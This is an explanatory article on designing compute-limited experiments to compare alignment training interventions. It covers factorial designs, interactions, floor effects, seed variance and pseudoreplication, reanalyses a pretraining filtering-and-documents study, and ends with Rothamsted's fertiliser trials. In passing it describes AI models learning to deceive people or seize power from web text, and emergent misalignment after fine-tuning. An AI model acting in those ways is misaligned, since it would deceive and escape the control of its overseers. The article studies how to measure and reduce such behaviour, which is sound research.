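# Designing efficient experiments to compare alignment training interventions under compute limits

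## Training runs, interventions and the basic terms of experimental design

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and its later behaviour depends partly on what those documents contain. Researchers who want a better aligned model, one that acts as its developers intend even in situations they did not foresee, can therefore remove some documents, add others, or rewrite the examples that the model imitates. A deliberate change of this kind is an alignment data intervention. To test one, researchers train a model with the change and compare it with a model that lacks it. A run is one training of one model under one combination of interventions. Runs take so much compute that most groups have more candidate interventions than runs. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) puts a single run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model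 at about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip.

The design of experiments is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which combinations of treatments to try, so as to learn the most from a small number of trials. It grew out of farm trials, where a field holds only so many plots, and its methods later spread to chemical plants, medicine and computer simulation, where the problem is much the same.

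### Stages of training and kinds of intervention

Developers train a model in stages, and each later stage starts from the checkpoint, or saved state, that the previous one produced. In pretraining, the first stage, the model starts with random weights (its adjustable numbers) and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes these stages for six open models. The team pretrained the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes most of the compute, so the team settled its main choices beforehand with small experiments. Midtraining then continued the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with more long documents, reasoning, code and records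 of AI agents at work. In post-training, the last stage, the team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcomes and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five and fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues use it for roughly the last tenth of the training that precedes post-training. Describing an intervention as "add these documents" is therefore incomplete unless the description also gives the stage and the number of tokens.

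Four kinds of intervention recur in the recent literature.

- Filtering removes documents, as when Tice and colleagues took most discussion of AI out of a training corpus.
- Added synthetic documents are texts that a language model writes for the purpose, such as the fictional stories about admirable AIs that Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used at the AI company Anthropic.
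- Documents about a model specification discuss the written account of how a developer wants its model to behave, and Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on them between pretraining and fine-tuning.
- Altered fine-tuning data changes the example conversations themselves: Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait in front of each training example, and the trained model then showed much less of the trait once the instruction was gone.

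A team has to test an intervention in its own training pipeline, because an effect published for one pipeline may not appear in another. In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described three runs of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One run included 340 million tokens of the documents about aligned AIs from Tice and colleagues, another included the same amount about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this midtraining step. After reasoning post-training, the three still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but their average scores did not differ significantly on tests where the model acts as an agent. The model, the quantity of documents and the post-training all differed from those in Tice and colleagues' study, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

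### The allocation problem and its two aims

Suppose a team has *k* interventions, each either on or off, and enough compute for *N* runs. There are 2^*k* possible combinations: 32 for five interventions and 1,024 for ten. A full factorial design runs all of them, and a fractional factorial design runs a balanced selection. The usual practice in machine learning is a one-factor-at-a-time comparison, or ablation table, with a baseline run plus one run for each intervention added alone. Another version starts with all the interventions and removes one at a time. Kutasov and colleagues did this with the steps of the procedure that generated one of their fine-tuning datasets. The trained model's misalignment rate was 2% without the step in which Claude rewrote the prompts, within the error bars of the full procedure, and 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote the answers. The comparison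 clearly identifies rewriting the answers as the important step, but it cannot show what would happen with both steps missing.

The choice of training runs depends on whether the team wants to learn what each intervention does or to choose the best combination and train with it. Behavioural scientists who build health programmes from separate components distinguish these aims in a framework called the multiphase optimization strategy. From a "conclusion-priority" perspective, researchers keep a component only if its effect is statistically significant. *A factorial experiment grounded in the multiphase optimization strategy*, the protocol for a trial of viral suppression among people who inject drugs, objects that a non-significant result may mean the trial missed a real effect. From a "decision-priority" perspective, researchers use the data they have to build the best package, taking cost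 into account. They may drop a component that works if it adds too little to the others to justify the burden. *Investigating the added effects of guidance in digital psychological self-care*, the protocol for an alcohol treatment trial, considers clinicians' time as well as drinking when it compares forms of guidance. An AI developer would consider compute, or lost performance on ordinary tasks, instead of clinicians' time.

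*Studies Using the Multiphase Optimization Strategy in Digital Mental Health* divides the choice of components into three steps. The researchers first set the smallest effect that would matter, then set aside the components that fall short of it, and finally choose the best combination of the rest. Choosing components also changes how much error is tolerable. In IMPROVE-2, a trial of seven components of a psychological therapy, the researchers allowed a 10% false-positive rate instead of the customary 5%. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* explains that they considered it worse to discard an active component than to keep an inactive one. The same reasoning applies to a developer choosing a data mix, provided an inactive ingredient is inexpensive and harmless. It applies less well to a researcher who publishes the claim that an intervention works, since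 other people will build on it. That researcher needs a good estimate of every effect the claim mentions, while the developer doesn't need one for an intervention that has no chance of being chosen, and errors matter to the developer only if they change the choice.

### Main effects and interactions

A factor is something the experimenter varies, and its levels are the settings tried. An alignment data intervention usually has two levels, off and on, which statisticians code as −1 and +1. For example, factor A could be a set of documents about a model specification, and factor B a set of rewritten fine-tuning answers. The table gives invented rates of misaligned behaviour for the four combinations of their levels.

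| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| **A off** | 50% | 30% |
| **A on** | 40% | 10% |

A main effect is the average result with a factor on minus the average with it off, taken over all settings of the other factors. For A that is (40 + 10)/2 − (50 + 30)/2, or −15 points. For B it is (30 + 10)/2 − (50 + 40)/2, or −25 points. The −15 for A is the average of a 10-point drop when B is off and a 20-point drop when B is on.

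That dependence is an interaction. Subtracting A's effect with B off from its effect with B on gives the difference of differences, −20 − (−10) = −10. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, define the interaction as half of this, here −5, and "interaction" will mean the halved figure from here on. Halving makes the interaction one average minus another, like a main effect. The cells where A and B have the same setting average (50 + 10)/2 = 30, and the cells where they differ average (40 + 30)/2 = 35, so the interaction is 30 − 35 = −5.

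An ablation table would contain only the 50%, 40% and 30% results. Adding up the separate improvements gives an expected 20% with both interventions on, whereas the true figure in this invented example is 10%. The error is harmless here because using both interventions is still the best choice. But if the combined run had come out at 45%, the ablation table would have been the same, and a team that trusted it would have added A to a recipe that was better without it.

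Such interactions occur in alignment training, but not reliably. Li and colleagues cut Qwen2.5-32B's misalignment rate from 68% to 5% by combining specification documents with fine-tuning on aligned conversations, and neither alone came close to that result. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) then approximately reproduced a smaller experiment from the same work, using six models. In this experiment, the documents explain a liking for cream cheese by a broader value, either affordability or attachment to America, and the fine-tuning data expresses the cheese preference without giving the reason. If the method works as intended, documents and fine-tuning together should shift the broader value by more than the sum of their separate effects. Of the twelve interactions (six models, two values), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were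 indistinguishable from zero. Baines and colleagues report the full difference of differences, so their largest figure, 0.199 for affordability in Mistral-Nemo, is an interaction of about 0.10 in the halved convention. Readers comparing interactions across papers need to check for this factor of two.

In a starker case from the same study, models assign ships to trade routes. Midtraining on a charter of rules led one model to follow the charter in 90% of test cases when the later fine-tuning examples were consistent with both the charter and profit-seeking. When the researchers replaced 2% of those examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. An experiment with a single fine-tuning dataset would have missed how sensitive the effect of midtraining was to that data.

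### How precisely a design measures an effect

Two runs with identical data still give different results if their seeds differ. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. We write σ for the standard deviation of results among such runs, and assume that σ is the same for every combination and that the runs are independent.

In a balanced two-level design each factor is on in half of the *N* runs. The balance also holds between factors: among the runs with A on, B is on in half, and likewise among the runs with A off. B's main effect therefore raises or lowers both of A's averages equally and cancels when the experimenter subtracts one from the other. Each average covers N/2 runs and has variance σ²/(N/2), or 2σ²/N. The variances of two independent averages add when one subtracts them, so the main effect has variance 4σ²/N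 and

standard error of a main effect = 2σ/√N.

The number of factors does not appear in this formula because every run is used in the comparison for every factor. The halved interaction is also a difference between two averages of N/2 runs, so it has the same standard error, and the full difference of differences has twice that. In IMPROVE-2, researchers needed 632 participants to detect a small effect of any one component, and they used the same 632 to test all seven. Seven separate two-group trials with the same power would have needed about seven times as many participants.

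The one-factor-at-a-time comparison has *k* + 1 arms, the baseline and one for each intervention. With equal arms, each contains N/(k + 1) runs and its average has variance σ²(k + 1)/N. The effect of an intervention is the difference between its arm and the baseline, so

standard error, one factor at a time = σ√(2(k + 1)/N).

With k interventions, the variance of the one-factor-at-a-time estimate is (k + 1)/2 times that of the balanced design. With a single intervention the designs are identical. With five, the variances are 12σ²/N and 4σ²/N, so the one-factor-at-a-time design needs three times as many runs for the same precision. Suppose σ is 3 points and twelve runs are available. The one-factor-at-a-time design then has two runs per arm and a standard error of 3 points, while a balanced selection of twelve combinations has a standard error of 1.7 points. (Running only some of the combinations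 causes aliasing, which makes some effects hard or impossible to tell apart.) The one-factor-at-a-time design is less efficient because the runs in arm A contribute nothing to the estimate for B. Giving the baseline more runs helps a little, since every comparison uses it. At the best split the baseline gets √k times as many runs as each other arm, and for five interventions the variance is then still about 2.6 times that of the balanced design.

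The gap can be far wider for a team that wants to pick a combination. Suppose there are no interactions and the team wants to predict the result with all five interventions on. With a balanced design, the prediction is the overall average plus half of each main effect, and its variance is 6σ²/N. With an ablation table, the team must add five differences to the baseline, and the noise in the baseline enters again with each difference, so the variance is 126σ²/N, or 21 times as large. An extra arm with all five on would avoid this addition, but the team would still have to add differences to predict any other combination it did not run.

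Ablation tables still have advantages. They estimate the effect of adding one intervention to the existing recipe with everything else off, which is the relevant quantity if a developer plans to adopt at most one change. A main effect averages over recipes that the developer may never use. Ablation tables are also easy to read, and a failed run does less damage because losing one arm leaves the other comparisons intact.

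### Why a run counts once

*N* in these formulas is the number of runs, not the number of test questions. An evaluation may contain thousands of questions, so counting them makes the error bars look very small. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of a researcher testing whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing one male brain and one female brain five times each yields ten numbers, as does weighing five brains of each sex once, but ten weighings of two brains give almost no evidence of a difference between the sexes. The sample size is the number of experimental units, which are the things the experimenter independently assigns to a treatment. In the paper's words, "sample size is where you randomise". The paper also examines 200 animal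 studies in which researchers treated a parent and measured the offspring. Only 22% had replicated the right unit, and 46% had inflated their sample size by counting something else.

A training run is like the treated parent. Researchers apply the intervention once per run, and the run's random seed affects every answer the finished model gives. Asking more questions only measures that one model more precisely. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points and a finite set of questions adds an error of 1.5 points, a single result has a total standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Using four times as many questions would halve the 1.5 and reduce the total to about 4.1. Averaging two runs of each kind, instead of using one, would reduce it to 3.0.

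How much training runs vary depends heavily on what is measured. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and its accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, and the 7.7-point range exceeded every effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting from single runs. They estimated that the variation from training was roughly twice the sampling error of their 1,000 test items. The share of Greek in the model's reasoning, however, did not change across the three seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average benchmark score of a 3-billion-parameter model varied by only 0.5 points over three seeds, while on a grammar test the baseline varied by 1.6 points and the measured effect changed sign. Researchers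 also cannot remove the variation by fixing only one of its sources. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the starting weights and the data order of a 300-million-parameter model, together and separately, with five models each time. Either source alone produced nearly as much spread in the model's prediction error as both together.

Measures of alignment can vary between training seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They scored 720 responses per model and trained with two seeds. Two of twelve open models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three more with only one. A single-seed study could have reported any of those three as susceptible or as safe. Single seeds are nevertheless common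 because repeating a training run takes more compute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning dataset, and its uncertainty estimates reflect variation in the evaluation data but not the full variation between runs. The intervals that Baines and colleagues give for their twelve interactions also come from one seed each. The six "clearly positive" interactions are therefore distinguishable from noise in the test questions, but some might not remain positive if the models were retrained.

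A planner therefore needs a value for σ before choosing *N*, but a few runs give only a rough estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. If σ equals their estimate of 4.4 points, a team that wants a standard error of 2 points for each of five interventions needs about 20 runs in a balanced design, or about 58 if it varies one factor at a time.

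## Filtering documents and adding documents: a two-by-two comparison in pretraining

Repeating a run is most expensive in pretraining. Tice and colleagues estimate that one end-to-end run of their 6.9-billion-parameter model costs $35,000, assuming $1.75 per GPU hour, so a balanced experiment with 20 runs would cost $700,000. They trained one model, with one seed, for each condition. Four of those models form a complete two-by-two factorial design, whose factors are filtering documents out of the training data and adding new ones.

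The experiment tests an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. The web contains a lot of writing about AIs that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to predict this writing may behave the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. To reduce this risk, a developer could remove such writing from the training data or add documents in which AIs behave well.

### Eleven models in a grid of fourteen

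The team filtered documents using a list of keywords. Some, such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", flagged a document on their own, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The team wanted the list to catch all 230 of its hand-labelled examples of writing about misaligned AI and accepted many false alarms, so the filter also removed plenty of harmless technical text. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. The team repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the total at 550 billion tokens, so the filtered data has slightly more repetition as well as less text about AI.

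For each of 2,671 test questions, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. Either set made up about 1% of the training tokens. The team inserted the documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, during midtraining only, or in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. The models with late insertion could start from existing checkpoints, so they took much less compute to train.

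Each test question describes a high-stakes situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The 2,671 questions mentioned above are based on articles, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety. Another 1,503 are based on a textbook. The team wrote no documents for these, so they test whether an effect extends beyond the situations the documents cover. The grid below gives the percentage of article-sourced questions on which each base model (the model before post-training) chose the misaligned action.

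| Documents added | When | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 30.9 |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Aligned | After midtraining | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8 | empty |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2 | empty |
| Misaligned | After midtraining | 73.5 | empty |

The three empty cells limit what we can learn from the experiment about filtering. In a filtered corpus, the misaligned documents would be almost the only text about AI. They might have a much stronger effect than in an unfiltered corpus, or a weaker one if the model needs background knowledge to understand them. The grid tests neither possibility, so an average effect of filtering can only cover models trained with aligned documents or with no added documents.

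### What the fourth cell adds

The experiment did not have all four cells of the two-by-two at first. In the draft that Tice and colleagues posted in December 2025, the model with aligned documents also had filtered training data. Its misalignment rate was 4%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered baseline. Because the two models differed in both filtering and added documents, the comparison could not show how much of the drop was due to the documents alone. The later version of the paper added an unfiltered model with aligned documents, along with a much larger set of documents.

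In the completed table, the two interventions together lower the rate from 44.7% to 4.2%, a fall of 40.5 points. If we count filtering first, it accounts for 13.8 of these points and the documents for 26.7. If we count the documents first, they account for 35.5 and filtering for 5.0. Averaged over the two orders, the main effects are −9.4 points for filtering and −31.1 for the documents. The documents account for more of the fall in either order. Tice and colleagues conclude that the small extra benefit of filtering does not justify the complexity of filtering a large corpus and the risk of losing useful data.

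An ablation table would have contained only the baseline and the two single interventions. Adding their effects to the baseline predicts a combined rate of 44.7 − 13.8 − 35.5 = −4.6%, which is impossible. The actual rate was 4.2%, so the difference of differences is 4.2 − (−4.6) = +8.8 points, or an interaction of +4.4 points in the halved convention. Taken at face value, the positive sign means that the interventions partly duplicate each other, because filtering lowers the rate less once the aligned documents have been added.

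### How a floor creates an interaction

Much of that +8.8 was unavoidable. Without added documents, filtering lowered the rate by 13.8 points. With them, the rate was already down to 9.2%, so filtering could have lowered it by at most 9.2 points. The difference of differences therefore had to be at least 13.8 − 9.2 = +4.6, whatever the filter did to the model. This floor effect appears whenever one intervention brings a score so close to its limit that a second can barely improve it further, and it is not evidence about whether the two act on the model in related ways.

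One remedy is to measure the effects in log-odds. The odds of a misaligned answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the misalignment rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 50% has log-odds of zero. As the rate approaches 0%, the log-odds fall without limit, so an intervention can always lower them further. The next table shows the log-odds in brackets.

| | No documents added | Aligned documents added |
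|---|---|---|
| **Unfiltered** | 44.7% (−0.21) | 9.2% (−2.29) |
| **Filtered** | 30.9% (−0.80) | 4.2% (−3.13) |
| **Effect of filtering** | −13.8 points (−0.59) | −5.0 points (−0.84) |

On the log-odds scale, filtering has a larger effect when the documents are present. The difference of differences is −0.84 − (−0.59) = −0.25, which has the opposite sign to the +8.8 points. If the two effects added up in log-odds, the combined model would have had a rate of 5.3%, and its actual rate was slightly lower. The interventions therefore appear to overlap when measured in percentage points and to reinforce each other when measured in log-odds.

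The better scale depends on what the comparison is for. A developer who expects the model to face a million situations like these cares about the number of misaligned actions, which percentage points measure directly. Filtering would prevent 138,000 misaligned actions without the aligned documents and 50,000 with them. For a researcher who wants to predict the effect of filtering on a model with a different starting rate, log-odds are often a better choice, because a constant shift in log-odds never predicts an impossible rate. But the effects of interventions need not add up on that scale either. On the textbook questions, the four rates are 39.6% with neither intervention, 21.7% with filtering, 5.9% with documents and 4.0% with both. The difference of differences is +16.0 points and +0.45 in log-odds. The two signs agree here, but the log-odds interaction has the opposite sign from the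 one on the article questions.

Log-odds are also hard to measure precisely when the rate is near zero. The combined model's rate of 4.2% has a standard error of about one percentage point across prompt formats. Going from one standard error below that rate (3.2%) to one above it (5.2%) changes the log-odds by 0.5, which is twice the size of the interaction.

A team should therefore choose its scale before seeing any results, and write down how large an interaction would change its decision. Otherwise it could pick the scale that gives the interaction the sign it wants. It should also publish the rate in every cell, so that readers with another purpose can convert the results to the other scale. Better still, it can choose test questions that even the best combination is likely to fail fairly often. Log-odds are nearly linear in the rate between about 20% and 80%, so the two scales seldom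 disagree by much in that range.

### The same comparison after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, first fine-tuning it on 2.15 million conversations and then training it on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the models with four system prompts (standing instructions that precede the question). One contained only directions for answering. The others told the model that it was an AI assistant, a helpful AI assistant, or a "helpful, honest, and harmless" one. The rates below are percentages for the article-sourced questions. The documents were present throughout training.

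| System prompt | Neither | Filtered | Documents | Both | Difference of differences, points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 34.9 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 15.6 | +6.5 | +0.38 |
| AI assistant | 41.0 | 31.4 | 12.4 | 10.6 | +7.8 | +0.24 |
| Helpful | 40.3 | 32.5 | 14.1 | 10.8 | +4.5 | +0.03 |
| Helpful, honest, harmless | 33.5 | 27.7 | 9.3 | 7.3 | +3.8 | +0.01 |

The bottom row shows an almost pure floor effect. Filtering lowers the odds of a misaligned answer by 23 or 24% with or without the added documents, but the reduction in percentage points shrinks from 5.8 without them to 2.0 with them.

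The top row, with instructions only, differs because the effect of filtering changes direction. Filtering lowers the rate by 4.1 points when there are no added documents, but raises it by 2.4 points, from 13.2 to 15.6, when there are. Changing the scale cannot remove this pattern, because any scale that keeps the rates in the same order will still put 15.6 above 13.2. If the pattern is real, a developer who already uses the aligned documents should not filter. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on filtered data alone is probably ignorant of the considerations behind misaligned actions. A plausible reason for the pattern is that such a model might learn less from later examples.

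But the other results give little support to that reading. The increase disappears with each of the other three system prompts. It recurs on the textbook questions with instructions only, where the rate rises from 9.6% to 12.8%, but those answers come from the same two models, so they are not independent evidence. The pattern is reversed among the models that received their documents after midtraining, where filtering seems to help with instructions only (11.9% against 15.2%) and to hurt with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt (12.4% against 9.4%). If filtering made little difference and individual models varied slightly for other reasons, we would expect differences of two or three points in either direction.

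### What the error bars cover

The paper gives standard errors of 1.5 points for the 13.2% and 1.4 points for the 15.6%. These measure variation across eight prompt formats (four question layouts, each with two answer orders). Varying the order is sensible because small models often prefer whichever answer comes first. If the two errors are independent, the 2.4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so it is not clearly distinguishable from zero even by this measure.

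A test that treated each model's 2,671 questions as independent samples would give a standard error of just under one point for the difference between the models, so the 2.4-point difference would pass the usual 5% threshold. That test could correctly find that these two finished models differ, but it would not establish whether filtering caused the difference, because a change of seed alone could have produced it.

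This is pseudoreplication, the same mistake as treating ten weighings of two mouse brains as weighings of ten brains. The term comes from *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984). Hurlbert surveyed ecological field studies and found the mistake in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

One of Hurlbert's examples shows how more data makes the problem worse. An ecologist tests whether a herbicide affects beetles, when in fact it does not. The ecologist divides a field into two halves, which happen to hold 52 and 50 beetles per square metre, sprays one half and counts the beetles in several small samples from each. With three samples per half, a standard test gives a false positive 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The rate rises to 16% with 30 samples per half, 42% with 100 and 88% with 300, because more samples make the test more likely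 to detect the difference that existed before spraying. If the ecologist instead randomly assigns many small plots to the herbicide or the control, the false-positive rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

In the pretraining experiment, each model is one experimental unit, and the questions and prompt formats are repeated measurements of it. Tice and colleagues also report results at several checkpoints during midtraining to account for variance, but those checkpoints come from the same run and share its seed, so they too are repeated measurements of one unit. The paper correctly labels its error bars as variation over prompts, and a reader would be mistaken to treat them as a margin of error for the intervention.

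### Why the team covered more conditions instead

Hurlbert says that experiments with one unit per treatment may be the best option when the researcher expects a very large effect, needs only a rough estimate, or would find replicates very expensive. All three conditions apply to some extent here. Hurlbert objects only to using statistical tests that make the results seem firmer than they are.

Tice and colleagues say that they chose to train many small models rather than fewer, more capable ones, so that they could cover a wide range of data interventions, and that they lacked the compute for several seeds. Covering more conditions does provide a kind of repetition for the largest effect. The aligned documents lowered the base model's misalignment rate to 9.2% or less in all six models that received them, which covered three insertion times, each with and without filtering. The comparisons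 are not fully independent, since some models share checkpoints and all six are compared with the same two models trained without the documents. Even so, six drops of at least 26 points are hard to attribute to chance differences between seeds. OpenAI's follow-up and Baines and colleagues' tests of rules that the fine-tuning data did not demonstrate address the separate question of how far this result extends to other training pipelines.

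Their other defence is that recent work has found the course of language model training to be "surprisingly stable across seeds". Hurlbert discusses a similar argument from ecologists who skipped replicates because their tanks or enclosures were so alike. Hurlbert replies that two units always differ in some way, and that if they really are as similar as the researchers believe, two units per treatment would be enough. The evidence on stability also has to cover the quantity being compared, because runs can follow much the same course in general ability to predict text and still differ by several points on questions about deception.

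The paper's own results show signs of such variation. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the post-trained model with aligned documents throughout scored 74%, while the baseline, the filtered model and the model with both interventions scored between 83% and 85%. It is not obvious why documents about well-behaved AIs would lower science scores only when the rest of the corpus is unfiltered. Tice and colleagues suggest that differences in the order of the training data may have caused some of the fluctuations on such benchmarks, and acknowledge that they could not measure variation across seeds.

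The result for the model that received misaligned documents throughout training is also puzzling. After post-training, this model was less misaligned than the baseline with every system prompt, by 8 to 16 points, whereas the models that received such documents late were more misaligned. The paper suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. But the same run had already produced an unexpected result in midtraining, when the misalignment rate fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps although the share of misaligned documents had not changed. The timing of the documents could have a real effect, or the run could simply be unusual. The most direct test would be a second run with another seed.

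The project's December draft reported that further fine-tuning on harmless tasks returned some models to the misalignment rates they had before post-training. When Tice and colleagues repeated the test with far more data and a slightly different mix, the pattern disappeared, and they added a note that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

Without repeated runs, the two-by-two has only four results from which to estimate four quantities (the overall average, two main effects and the interaction), so it can't also provide an estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation σ. One can still calculate how large σ would have to be to cast doubt on each result. With one run per cell, the standard error is σ for a main effect, 2σ for a difference of differences, and 1.4σ for a comparison of two single models. The last column below gives the value of σ at which each estimate would be only two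 standard errors from zero. This assumes the same σ in every cell, although rates near the floor probably vary less.

| Result on article-sourced questions | Estimate, points | σ that would put it in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, main effect, base models | −31.1 | 15.6 |
| Filtering, main effect, base models | −9.4 | 4.7 |
| Difference of differences, base models | +8.8 | 2.2 |
| Difference of differences, post-trained, instructions only | +6.5 | 1.6 |
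| Filtering with documents present, post-trained, instructions only | +2.4 | 0.8 |

The effect of the documents would be clear under any plausible amount of seed variation. If σ were as large as the 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found in their fine-tuning runs, the main effect of filtering would be borderline and the interactions would be indistinguishable from noise. The apparent harm from filtering is credible only if σ is below one point. If σ were 2 points, about six runs of each of the two models would be needed to reduce the standard error of that comparison to 1.2 points, half the apparent effect. Those twelve end-to-end runs would cost $420,000.

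## Blocking: fertiliser plots at Rothamsted and random seeds in training

Besides adding runs, researchers can reduce a standard error by arranging the runs so that part of the variation between them cancels out of the comparison. Agricultural researchers worked out how to do this in the 1920s at Rothamsted, a research station north of London. Their plots gave different yields even under identical treatment, much as training runs on identical data give different misalignment rates.

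### From long strips to random plots

Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, describes two of Rothamsted's oldest trials. In the Broadbalk wheat trial, which took its lasting form in 1852, each long plot received one fixed mixture of fertilisers. The estimated effect of most mineral salts therefore depends on the difference between a single pair of plots, a weakness the trial shares with an ablation table. In the Hoosfield barley trial, laid out the same year, the mineral fertilisers ran in strips along the field and the nitrogen fertilisers in strips across it, so the field contained every combination. Almost the whole field therefore contributes to the comparison of potash with no potash.

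But each form of nitrogen at Hoosfield occupied one continuous strip. All four plots with rape cake, a nitrogen-rich residue from pressing oilseed, did better than all four plots without nitrogen. Yates points out that a gradual change in soil fertility along the field could have produced the same result.

Ronald Fisher, Rothamsted's statistician, set out the principles for avoiding this in 1926. In a later note on *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher recalls that experimenters tended to confuse the work's two aims, greater precision and a valid estimate of error. Blocking improves precision. The experimenter divides the field into compact blocks of neighbouring plots and compares treatments within each block, so that soil differences between blocks cancel. To get a valid estimate of error, the experimenter also randomises, assigning treatments to the plots within each block by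 lot. No treatment is then systematically given better soil, and the remaining scatter is a fair measure of chance variation.

Fisher also rejected the maxim that an experimenter should ask Nature one question at a time, and recommended "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire" instead. Frank Yates, Fisher's successor at Rothamsted, gives a practical reason. Suppose one researcher tests fertilisers on the best available variety of a crop while another tests varieties at the customary level of fertiliser. If the second researcher finds a better variety, the first has three years of results on a variety that nobody will grow. An alignment team faces the same problem if it tests an intervention on a fine-tuning recipe that colleagues are about to replace. *The design and analysis of factorial experiments* (Yates, 1937) was intended for experimenters who already accepted this argument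 but had trouble laying out the designs.

### Twenty-four plots of peas

One of Yates's examples is a trial of nitrogen (N), phosphate (P) and potash (K) on peas at Biggleswade in Bedfordshire. Statistics students still use it because the programming language R includes it as a practice dataset called "npk". R Documentation's *Classical N, P, K Factorial Experiment* credits an exercise sheet from Imperial College London, but the dataset's total yield for each treatment matches the one Yates printed.

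Each fertiliser was either applied or not, which gives eight combinations, and three plots of each make 24. The experimenters used six blocks of four plots instead of the more obvious three blocks of eight, because larger blocks take in more variation in the soil. Each block therefore had only half of the combinations. Three blocks received those with an even number of fertilisers (none or two), and the other three received those with an odd number (one or three). The table uses the plot yields listed on RDocumentation, a website of R manuals, in pounds per plot (one-seventieth of an acre).

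| Block | Fertilisers and yield | | | | Block average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none 46.8 | NP 62.8 | NK 57.0 | PK 49.5 | 54.0 |
| 5 | none 51.5 | NP 52.0 | NK 49.8 | PK 48.8 | 50.5 |
| 6 | none 56.0 | NP 59.0 | NK 57.2 | PK 53.2 | 56.4 |
| 2 | N 59.8 | P 56.0 | K 55.5 | NPK 58.5 | 57.5 |
| 3 | N 69.5 | P 62.8 | K 55.0 | NPK 55.8 | 60.8 |
| 4 | N 62.0 | P 44.2 | K 45.5 | NPK 48.8 | 50.1 |

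Every block has two plots with nitrogen and two without, so a fertile block raises the average yields with and without nitrogen equally. The same is true of phosphate and potash. Two-way interactions are balanced too, because in every block any two fertilisers have the same setting in two plots and different settings in the other two.

The layout gives up a clean estimate of the three-way interaction, which is half the amount by which the interaction between two fertilisers changes when the third is present. This interaction equals the average of the plots with an odd number of fertilisers minus the average of those with an even number. Here that is the average of blocks 2, 3 and 4 minus the average of blocks 1, 5 and 6, or 2.5 pounds. Better soil in blocks 2, 3 and 4 could have produced the same figure, a problem statisticians call confounding with blocks. Based on the variation among blocks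 of the same type, the standard error is about 3.6 pounds, so the estimate provides almost no information about the interaction.

Yates considers this a good trade, because interactions among three or more factors are usually small compared with the experimental error. An experimenter who doesn't want to lose the three-way interaction altogether can use partial confounding, giving up a different interaction in each repetition and so keeping some information about all of them.

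### How much variation the blocks removed

The squared differences between each plot's yield and the overall average sum to 876.36. The three main effects and three two-way interactions account for 347.78 of this, and differences between block averages account for 343.30. The remaining 185.28 is the residual. The 24 plots give 23 independent comparisons. The effects use six of these and the blocks use five, so twelve remain, and the residual variance is 185.28/12 = 15.4.

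Ignoring the blocks would add their sum of squares, 343.30, to the residual. The residual variance would then be (343.30 + 185.28)/17 = 31.1, twice as large as with blocking.

The standard error of a main effect, 2σ/√N, is 1.6 pounds with the blocks and 2.3 without them. Nitrogen raised the yield by 5.6 pounds, which is significant either way. Potash lowered it by 4.0 pounds, or 2.5 standard errors with the blocks and 1.7 without. Significance at the 5% level requires a little over two standard errors, so the harm from potash is significant only in the analysis with blocks.

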